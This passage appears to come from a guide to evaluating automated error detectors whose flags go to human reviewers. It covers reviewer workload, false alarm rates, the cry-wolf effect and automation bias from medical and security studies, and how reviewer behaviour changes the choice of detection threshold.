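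Under severe noise, the features monitor flagged correct outputs far more often than wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks only the boxes the model reports, so it has nothing to flag when the model misses the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the features monitor on the rest.

### Reviewers and false alarms

When a person reviews the flagged outputs, the most direct measure of the workload is the number of outputs the reviewer checks for each error found, which is one divided by the detection precision. In the running example this is 1.8, compared with 12.5 for outputs picked at random. At half a minute per output, checking the 1,000 flagged outputs takes more than eight hours.

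For long recordings, the number of false alarms per case is easier to judge than the false alarm rate. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 position statement on swallowable cameras, sets a long-term aim of fewer than five false alarms per complete examination. With 10,000 images per examination, that would require a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the invented detector's rate.

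Reducing one kind of work can also increase another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. This halved the number of independent readings but increased arbitration, the step for settling disagreements, by 38%.

A flag on a wrong output prevents harm only if the reviewer acts on it. If a detector has recall *r* and reviewers act on a share *h* of its correct flags, the recall of the whole system is *rh*. For example, if the detector's recall is 70% and reviewers dismiss half of its correct flags, the system's recall is only 35%.

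Frequent false alarms can reduce *h*. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Huegli (2021), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, explains that how often people act on alarms depends on the alarms' precision. Airport screeners using an explosives detector with 30% precision ignored about half of its correct alarms on difficult targets.

Radiologists have similar complaints. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 18% found the rate of false alarms acceptable, and 34% said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. About half trusted the program when it agreed with them, but only 3% did when it disagreed. This is a bad sign for error detection, because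 a flag matters most when the reviewer would otherwise have accepted the output. But these are opinions, and the survey didn't measure how often the radiologists dismissed a correct alarm.

Experiments do not always find that precision changes how people respond to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, a 2026 study of road hazard warnings, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator experiments in which drivers responded to warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates. The cry-wolf effect is a real risk, but nobody can predict its size for a new system from precision alone.

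A reviewer who believes a false alarm may change a correct output to a wrong one, as an automatic correction can. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings of the same brain scans with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times.

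A false alarm can make a person miss a real problem elsewhere in the same image. CASRA's *Science Security* (2025), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a test with 112 trained screeners. They found fewer knives when an explosives alarm highlighted a harmless part of the X-ray image and the knife was elsewhere. The centre recommends that screeners inspect the whole image after every alarm.

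Most of these studies tested alarms about objects or diseases, not flags on another model's outputs. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) is closer to error detection, because it tested people who checked matches proposed by face recognition algorithms. As the settings became stricter, there were fewer false matches, but reviewers got worse at spotting those that remained. Their success also varied between algorithms with similar error rates. A team that improves its base model should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again.

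How reviewers respond to flags can reverse the choice of threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related work to designers who set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. The cost rule also leads to a low threshold when missed errors are very harmful. With *m* at 20 times *c*, the second invented detector, which catches 720 errors at a precision of 24%, was a better choice under that rule than the first, which catches 560 at 56%. But if reviewers act on 95% of the first detector's correct flags and only half of the second's, the first leads to 532 corrected errors and the second to 360, so the first becomes much the better choice.

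An evaluator can estimate *h* by adding outputs known to be wrong to the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they correct. The added errors should be ones the detector flags, mixed with its usual share of false alarms, because reviewers may behave differently in a test where most flags are right. The evaluator can also add correct outputs that the detector flags, to measure how often reviewers make them wrong.
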